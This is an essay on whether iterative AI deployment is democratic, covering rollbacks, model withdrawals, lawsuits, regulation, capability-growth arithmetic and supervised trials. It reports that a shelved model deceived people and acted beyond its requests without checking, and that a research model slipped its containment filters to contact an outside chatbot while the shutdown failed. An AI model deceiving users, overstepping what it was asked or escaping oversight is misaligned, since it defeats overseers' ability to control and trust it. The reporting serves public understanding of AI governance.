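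In its full account, OpenAI wrote that "AI and society have co-evolved", since people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier. The company decided to make this use a bigger part of its safety work. That was sensible, but again the company alone decided how to respond. It also said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the chatbot's default behaviour, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports. Its consultation on the Model Spec, published that August, fits this description but was advisory.

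For most users, the update was not a fait accompli, because getting it reversed took little more than a few angry posts. The conditions for reversing it were close to ideal. The fault was obvious to anyone who used the product, OpenAI still had the previous version, nobody had yet come to rely on the new one, and the company wanted to keep its users' trust. But the rollback would not have helped someone who stopped taking a medicine that weekend because the chatbot praised the idea.

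### Other changes at OpenAI's discretion

OpenAI set off another dispute over GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its admirers protested again, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

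A withdrawal can be a fait accompli too. People who had confided in GPT-4o for a year could not contest the decision before OpenAI made it, and afterwards they could only get used to a different model. The company had good reasons to stop maintaining an old product, and people may be better off without a model they find hard to leave. But the same complaint succeeded in August and failed in February, and OpenAI decided the outcome both times. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, one user in a thousand may be several hundred thousand people.

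OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 affected people who had never signed up to use it. When it launched on 30 September 2025, the company expected owners of copyrighted characters to opt out if they didn't want them used in videos. Owners objected, and on 3 October Altman announced that they would get much finer control, closer to an opt-in system. OpenAI had changed its principle in three days under pressure from people who were mostly not its users. But a film studio has lawyers, a well-known name and a body of copyright law that might support a claim for damages, while a translator whose clients use a chatbot instead has a comparable grievance without those advantages.

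In September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped before a release instead of correcting one afterwards. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them. The decision was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had been releasing models very quickly and expected this one to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help.

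Scientists asked about OpenAI's halted rollout mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people even debate the matter, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford was glad that a company would stop a release, but said such choices should not depend solely on its voluntary process. His objection is hard to answer because outsiders know that the model failed, but not by how much, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a rival had just launched something better. Unlike OpenAI, a carmaker has to meet braking standards that it didn't write. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

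The training pause of the same month followed a containment failure on 20 September. While working on a question, a research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training that model. The pause ended on 1 October.

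The incident tested a procedure that OpenAI had announced a month before. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that new monitoring tools would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and that staff would then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the run, so a pause would take an hour at most. On 20 September the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The failure showed that the power to stop a run depends on the shutdown mechanism working when it is needed. OpenAI learned quickly from its mistake, and by November it had described a central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

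These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety before its schedule, but they are weaker evidence of a change of course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, despite the measures they had taken by August, including staggered releases and OpenAI's first pause. OpenAI changed its safeguards and its timetable, and threw away a training run, but it kept the aim of building more capable models, which Dewey would also have considered open to revision.

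### Changes forced from outside

OpenAI could have refused to make any of these changes. It had much less choice in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority doubted that the company had a legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and it objected that nothing kept young children from using ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used data, adding an age check, and letting both users and non-users object to the use of their personal data for training.

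Italy managed this just four months after ChatGPT's launch because European law already covered personal data, and an authority whose board the Italian parliament elects was ready to enforce it. This is close to what Dewey had in mind when he wanted general rules in place before anyone knew how a particular case would turn out. The rules also limited the authority to protecting people's data, including that of non-users. A complaint that ChatGPT was undermining homework would have been outside its remit.

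Governments can also act without an order. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the US administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. The request came before the wide release, when intervention is easiest. But citizens can't vote on a private request or appeal against it, so it gives them less control than a law would, even if officials have the public's safety in mind.

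Lawsuits usually begin after the harm. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, arguing that its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families also sued, and regulators began to ask questions. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. The families helped to change a product that the company had been free to offer to children, but they had to show a severe injury to an identifiable person. A thousand pupils whose writing became slightly worse from using a chatbot would find it much harder to sue. A settlement also binds only those who sign it and leaves no ruling for other families to rely on.

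The votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, came earlier in the process. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict their construction. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Where building had not started, residents could contest the decision before it became a fait accompli for their town, and stopping it took little more than a campaign.

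However, the residents were deciding about land, water and electricity bills, so the results don't show what they think of chatbots. Some of the people who voted against a data centre probably use a chatbot every day. Their real power over the building gave them almost no control over the models that would run in it. A company can also build in the next county, where the neighbours may be poorer or less organised. If enough places refused, computing power would become more expensive and AI might develop more slowly, but nobody would have decided how fast it should develop or what it should be for.

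Outside pressure therefore worked when people could appeal to a legal right or an authority, and it changed only what that right or authority covered. Data protection law covered data, liability law covered injury, and planning law covered land, but none of them let anyone challenge the decision to train a more capable model.

### The arithmetic of pace

A new law could change the course of AI deployment, but laws take time. In July 2026, Illinois signed one that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, about 18 months after the signing. How much AI will change in that time depends on the measure used.

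One common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, the nonprofit that has staff working inside Anthropic. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to AI agents, and estimate how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. It may need only ten minutes to do so, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person five minutes.

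METR's researchers originally found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

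If *L* is the delay before the public can act and *D* is the doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during the delay. For Illinois, with a delay of 18 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 2^(18/3.6) = 32. If the trend lasts, the first auditors will examine models with horizons about 32 times as long as those of models that existed when the governor signed the law. With the older doubling time of seven months, the factor would have been only about 6.

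Extrapolating from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would be roughly 350 hours by January 2028, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, not a firm forecast, but a reasonable legislature would want to know that it was possible.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applied to the doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow by between about 23-fold and 47-fold over 18 months. The horizons were less certain than the doubling time, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth factor for Illinois is therefore more certain than the figure of 350 hours.

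A 32-fold longer horizon does not mean that a model is 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty increased more regularly with human time, so doublings of long horizons may represent more similar increases in difficulty, but nobody has yet tested this on tasks that take months.

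METR's tasks also make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work, because most of them have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. AI is still improving at messy work, though more slowly, and the tasks on which it improves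 fastest include coding and finding security flaws, which can matter a great deal to people who never see them.

For the public, the more important gap is between what a model can do and how it affects people. A model's task horizon may double before teachers change their lessons or firms change their contracts. This delay gives legislatures more time than the doubling rate suggests. But it can also hide a model's effects until its successors have arrived, and in that case a legislature that waits for evidence about the current model will always be regulating an old one.

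The arithmetic also doesn't mean that the Illinois law will be out of date when it takes effect, because a duty to undergo an audit applies to whatever models a developer has in 2028, including kinds that nobody had thought of in 2026. Rules that list particular tests or capabilities go out of date quickly. The public can cope with much of the uncertainty if laws specify who must examine a model and who can stop it, and leave the details to a body that can update them.

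Under the formula, people who want to act before AI has changed too much can either shorten the delay or lengthen the doubling time. At the present rate, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they would have to act within 7.2 months to keep growth to a factor of four. Italy acted that quickly by using an existing authority, but Illinois could not have set up a new system of audits in that time. With an 18-month delay, keeping growth to the same factor would require horizons to double no more than once every nine months.

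Developers can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking the law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed combining collective action by the leading companies with government measures that change their incentives and make them easier to monitor. Public authorities would have to be involved, which could give voters a say in the pace for the first time, but only if those authorities could set the pace as well as approve what the companies had agreed.

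Collingridge's advice suggests that the public can act without waiting for either, by keeping it easy to go back. A school can have pupils write some essays by hand every term, so that teachers still know how to teach essay writing and can see what the pupils can do themselves. A ministry that uses a chatbot for translation can keep a few translators on staff, with enough work to stay in practice. This costs money and may look wasteful while the chatbot works well. But it lets the ministry return to human translation in three years' time if it wants to, instead of having only other chatbots to choose from.

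## Public release, secret development and supervised trials compared

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that, although a product launch looks undemocratic compared with a vote in parliament, nobody has offered such a vote. If developers stopped releasing models, they would probably keep building them, and only a few companies and governments would know what the newest ones could do. In *Our principles*, Altman presents the choice as one between leaving power in the hands of a few and spreading it widely. Altman and Pachocki add that societies become fragile when power is concentrated and more resilient when it is shared.

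The defence has four premises:

1. Companies will build powerful models whether or not they release them.
2. If they don't release them, only a few companies and governments will know what the models can do.
3. A public can't form around consequences it can't see.
4. Release gives the public both knowledge and power.

If all four are true, release is more democratic than secrecy, but it could still fall well short of Dewey's standard.

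### Whether competition leaves a developer any choice

Developers usually support the first premise by arguing that a company that holds back loses ground to competitors, and a less careful one builds the model anyway. Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

Yet developers do sometimes hold back. On 30 November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model. In StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei explains that the company wanted better security and alignment first and was not responding to an incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals' time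 horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 30% in six weeks (1.4 months, and 2^(1.4/3.6) ≈ 1.3).

Two rivals have also made opposite choices about release. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) describes how Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of companies, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. Some people called GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". OpenAI's release made Anthropic's caution less useful to everyone else, though competition did not force Anthropic to release its own model.

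Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a careful company can influence its rivals. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one on safety and one on capability, and that this is a bad bargain if even the safest company isn't safe enough.

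The first premise is probably true of the industry as a whole, at least until governments intervene, but it is a poor excuse for any particular release. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. A company that makes that promise can't also claim that competition leaves it no choice.

### What people can know without a release

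Restricted access gives the second premise some support. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find unknown flaws in major operating systems when it withheld the model from the public in April 2026. *The Making of a Mythos*, a study from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes the resulting unequal access and urges India to secure its critical infrastructure. An Indian power company runs much of the same software as an American one, but may not be able to use the model that finds the flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

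But public release has not prevented secrecy either. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. A company can practise iterative deployment and secret development at the same time, releasing each model some months after its staff have moved on to a stronger one. The choice between release and secrecy is therefore less clear-cut than the defence assumes.

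A developer can also keep a model off the market without keeping it secret. Drug companies have to tell regulators a great deal about medicines that patients can't yet buy. The public already knows something about unreleased AI models. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But companies prefer to publicize their successes, so the public would need a legal right to see the less flattering results too.

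The third premise, Dewey's, is sound, but people can see the consequences of a technology without using it. In the 1950s, Americans organised against atmospheric nuclear tests although none of them had access to a bomb. To do so, they needed measurements and a government they could put pressure on. They knew that fallout was getting into milk, and from 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground.

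As for the fourth premise, access to a model gives people the power to do things with it, which is different from power over the company that makes it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's either/or leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers. If everyone has access through OpenAI, the company can describe itself as spreading power while remaining at the centre. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI is more generous to competitors, saying that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is true for a customer choosing between chatbots, but competition gives nobody a way to slow all the competitors down.

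### Experiments beyond the companies

Release lets people try things that developers never planned. Jensen and Ratner (2024), in *A call for democratic experimentation with AI*, a paper for the joint EASST/4S conference on science and technology studies, call this "experimentation in the wild". They examine four cases in which people outside the technology companies build AI, organise its use or change what it means. They consider such experiments democratic in the sense of Dewey, who saw democracy as a continuing process of inquiry and contestation, because more people gain a view of AI and a stake in it.

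A developer who quoted this in its own defence would be misreading the paper, because Jensen and Ratner mean experiments beyond, alongside or in conflict with companies' attempts to use people as test subjects and beta-testers. A million users rating a chatbot's answers would not qualify, but a group of translators might well if they took a downloadable model, trained it on their own glossaries and decided together which jobs they would refuse to give it.

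Jensen and Ratner propose ideals for a legitimate experiment: it should deal with real tensions and controversies, give the people with a stake in it participation and rights, and leave room for different approaches. The translators would do well on all of these. An ordinary release does well on variety, because people find many uses for a chatbot, but it gives them no rights over the experiment. These ideals therefore favor publishing weights over hosting a chatbot, which is awkward because published weights are also the hardest kind of release to undo.

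### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a better defence of openness in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep most people from getting dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best closed ones.

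A government that insisted on nonproliferation would have to keep extending its restrictions, first to downloadable models, then to paid access, and perhaps to the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the policy brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail, and the damage would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences.

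They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software to find flaws. For years fuzzers have found far more flaws than any human could, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. For biological weapons, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

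Narayanan and Kapoor allow for stronger measures, but say an intervention needs more justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their tools, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A licence for every model would need more justification on the first two grounds, and the US administration's private request that OpenAI stagger a release needed more on the third, because no legislature had set the terms.

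This is a strong case against broad licensing, but it supports developers less than it seems to. They write that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, so somebody else must pay for it. They include schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses among those that need better defences. In Dewey's terms, a hospital that has to replace its computers because of other people's releases is accommodating itself to them. Legislators could use a levy to shift some of the cost back to developers without weakening the defences.

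They also concede that the transition won't be smooth, and that the US government is not known for the patient, coordinated policymaking that resilience requires. Restricting access may help in the short run by giving defenders time. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, since a staged release also gives defenders a few months. The benefit depends on whether a hospital with two computer technicians can do anything useful in that time.

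Events in 2026 have also weakened the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI's benefits and risks lie mainly in deployment rather than development. The breach of the Australian Medicare website and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both happened before any customer was involved. Resilience would still have helped the Australian agency, whose website had an exploitable weakness, but the agency would not have learned through resilience alone that it was part of somebody's research.

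### Whether the stakes are still low

When OpenAI argued for iterative deployment in 2023, it assumed that people would work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It also gave three examples of what could change its plans by shifting the balance of benefit and harm. By December 2026, there was evidence on each.

| Possible shift | Evidence by December 2026 | Has it happened? |
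|---|---|---|
| Releases empower malicious actors | OpenAI classed a model's hacking abilities as Critical; Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Releases disrupt society and the economy | Some occupations have lost many jobs, but not the economy as a whole | In part |
| Releases speed up an unsafe race | Both companies' leaders have called for a slower pace | Largely, by the developers' own account |

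The economic evidence is the hardest to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their 2026 essay that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%. A year earlier, they had noted substantial job losses in a few occupations, including translation. Fauchet cites a Pew survey of June 2026 in which 71% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, which is evidence of worry but not of actual job losses.

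OpenAI has changed some of its plans. *AI policy window* quotes the company's chief scientist urging "extreme caution" and calls for shared standards for when development should slow or stop. But OpenAI still plans to deploy continuously, and *Pacing our model development* says its slowdown was not a pause on all research, training or products.

Stakes also depend on the model and the use. Asking a chatbot to explain fractions is about as risky as it was in 2023, and a different model's ability to break into well-defended computers is no reason to stop it. But the stakes for the strongest models are no longer low in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI can't justify releasing them on the original condition that stakes are low. People would also most want to influence the direction of these models.

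### When only staff take part

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) extends the term "iterative deployment" to include limited use of a model by the company's own staff.

The company can learn from its staff, so the claim about learning still holds. The claim about adjustment fails because schools and legislatures can't get used to a model they have never encountered. The claim about steering also fails, because the developer chooses what to try, its employees see the results and its managers decide what to change. Outsiders may still bear some of the risk, as the Australian government did.

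Employees are not a substitute for the affected public, since the company hires them, pays them and can dismiss them. But the public knows about the debate over unreleased models largely because employees and others close to the debate talked to Mills. Some of her sources wanted to stop training new models, and researchers told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anonymous sources are a weak basis for oversight, though, because readers can't question them and the companies can answer in general terms. OpenAI, for example, told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic told her that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

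Anthropic also told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason not to treat secrecy as the cautious choice. She reports that some people want the most capable models to stay inside the companies permanently, with outsiders getting products for business, science and mathematics. Altman has rejected the similar idea of one lab holding AI and sharing the gains. If companies kept their most capable models internal, they could no longer use the democratic argument for release, because they wouldn't be releasing the models that matter most.

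Part of the democratic claim could still hold if internal deployment were less private. A developer could announce when staff start using a new model, what they use it for and which outsiders it might affect. Someone outside the company would also need the power to stop the deployment.

### Thresholds without an enforcer

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November seems to go in this direction. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but they would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

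They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual next words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction. A shared scale would be useful if everyone used the same text. But a model can pick up dangerous skills in later training without getting better at predicting text, so perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for safeguards.

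The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it would decide. OpenAI calls the proposal a starting point, so it would be unfair to expect a finished treaty, but the company had been more specific about institutions before. In its summer plan, it wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, found this demand awkward given OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

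Enforcement has long been a weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an earlier OpenAI plan left policymakers to build most of its system, and that the plan's evaluator, unlike the regulator in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, could not block a deployment. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and two limits on the speed of development. One would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the other would limit the pace of frontier development generally.

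A law like that would give an official the power to refuse, which OpenAI's thresholds so far do not. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Both companies invite the public to help decide how fast AI development should go, but neither offers it a vote on where that development should lead.

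### The third option: bounded trials

A supervised trial is a middle option between releasing a product to everyone and keeping it secret. A public body can try the product at several sites until a set end date, with public goals, a comparison group and published results. Such a trial is one small-scale round of the experimentalist cycle.

| | Public release | Secret development | Supervised trial |
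|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The developer | The developer, sometimes with a government | A public body, with people whom the trial affects |
| Observation | The developer; everyone else in part | Staff and selected evaluators | Independent researchers, who publish the results |
| Revision | The developer, unless a law or court intervenes | The developer | The public body; the trial ends unless it votes again |
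| Main advantage | Reveals many uses and faults quickly | The developer can stop before the model spreads | Shows what would have happened without the product |
| Main weakness | Hard to undo once people depend on it | Outsiders can't object to what they don't know | Slow, and limited to effects that stay local |

Self-driving cars have followed a path a little like this. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how far engineers could scale up each round of testing. Few people think the companies should have put a million unproven cars on the road in the first year to learn faster.

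The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for supervised trials. Every member state must set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The company agrees on a plan with a public authority, which can suspend the test if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't face administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage to others. The Act also lets companies test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, which can be extended by up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and they can withdraw.

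A sandbox therefore gives a public authority some power to observe and revise. The authority has less influence over framing, because the company brings the product and chooses its purpose. The authority writes a report at the end but may publish it only if the company agrees. The Act doesn't require a comparison group, so a company could leave a sandbox without anyone learning whether the product was better than what people did before.

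Spain, which ran an early pilot, selected 12 high-risk AI systems and used the experience to write guidance on complying with the Act, but the pilot did not test whether the systems improved people's lives. The longest record comes from finance, where Britain opened a sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it than comparable firms outside. Investors evidently took admission as a good sign, but the figure does not measure whether customers got better loans or safer accounts.

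Social labs have almost the opposite strengths. Researchers, officials, businesses and citizens meet repeatedly to diagnose a problem, try small solutions in a real setting and revise them after each round. Participants can therefore decide what the problem is before anyone proposes a product. The European project NewHoRRIzon ran 19 social labs on how to make research more responsive to society. The labs produced pilot projects and participants learned a good deal, but participants in such labs can't normally make a company or funding body adopt their recommendations. Organisers have also paid less attention to sharing their findings more widely. A good trial would need a lab's openness in choosing the problem and a sandbox's legal authority over the company.

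### A trial of AI tutors in twenty schools

Suppose an elected education authority runs 200 secondary schools and is short of mathematics teachers. Before looking at any product, it asks teachers, parents and pupils what they want help with. They agree that twelve-year-olds should get better at solving problems on their own, so the main measure will be a test taken without AI. The authority will also record teachers' working hours and complaints.

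Twenty schools volunteer, with about 100 pupils each. Ten, chosen by lottery, get an AI tutor. The other ten get the same amount of money for human help, such as retired teachers who come in two afternoons a week. Without the lottery, the most enthusiastic schools might choose the tutor, and nobody could separate the tutor's effect from that of the schools' enthusiasm.

During the year, the developer may change the tutor only to repair a safety fault, which it must announce. University researchers publish their method before they see any results, and publish the results whatever they are. Pupils can refuse the tutor and get human help instead. A panel that includes teachers and parents can stop the trial if pupils come to serious harm, or if the schools using the tutor are three marks behind by midwinter. The tutor is switched off in June unless the authority votes to keep it, and in November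 the pupils take another test on how much they have retained.

Twenty schools can detect only fairly large effects. If schools' average marks typically differ by *s* and each group has *n* schools, a difference between the groups could easily be due to chance unless it exceeds roughly

2.1 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With *s* = 5 marks and *n* = 10, the limit is 4.7 marks, and a gain that large would be remarkable for any tutor. The researchers can lower the limit by testing pupils at the start and comparing schools' improvement over the year. If improvement varies by only 2 marks between schools, the limit falls to 1.9. To halve that, the authority would need four times as many schools. The authority should therefore not announce that the tutor is harmless just because the researchers find no difference.

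### What the trial would cost

The most obvious drawback of a trial is that, if the tutor works, pupils in 190 other schools wait a year for it. Suppose a good tutor adds 4 marks a year and a bad one takes away 2, and let *p* be the probability that this one is good. If the authority introduces it everywhere at once, the expected gain in the first year is 4*p* marks per pupil and the expected loss is 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is one third, so a fairly hopeful authority might skip the trial if it could easily drop a bad tutor after a year. A trial is most valuable when the decision will be hard to reverse. If contracts and changed habits kept a bad tutor in place for five years, the expected loss would be 10(1 − *p*), and *p* would have to exceed about 71% to justify skipping the trial.

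The model will also be out of date by the end of the trial. At the recent rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so the developer will want to sell the schools a newer version by June. Some of what the authority learns may still apply to that version, such as whether pupils should have to attempt a problem before the tutor helps. The authority could start a new group of schools each autumn, but it would always be testing older models than those on the market.

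Vendors can capture a trial without breaking any rule. A developer might supply the tutor for free, train the teachers and help write the test, until the authority had no one left who could judge the product independently. Companies may also join a trial mainly for the publicity, as the British sandbox suggests. The authority can reduce these risks by paying for the tutor, trying two competing products and giving the developer no part in choosing the measures. These steps make the trial more expensive, and a poor district may find the free offer hard to refuse.

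Keeping AI out of the comparison schools is also difficult, because pupils have phones. Suppose using an AI tutor adds 4 marks to a pupil's score, and 90% of pupils in the tutor schools use one. If no pupils in the comparison schools used AI, the tutor would add 3.6 marks to the difference between the groups. If 40% of them use a chatbot at home and benefit as much from it, the tutor adds only 4 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2 marks, barely more than the smallest difference the trial can detect.

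Some effects of AI tutors would spread beyond any set of trial schools. If tutors reduced the demand for mathematics teachers, fewer students might train as teachers, and the shortage would appear years later in districts that never took part. Translators compete for clients across whole countries, so a trial in one town would be poor evidence of how AI translation affects them. A model that can break into computers is even harder to test in a contained trial, because the software it attacks is used everywhere and one careless test can reach any of it. An education authority can reasonably try tutors before deciding whether to adopt them, but a decision about that kind of model has to come before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff.
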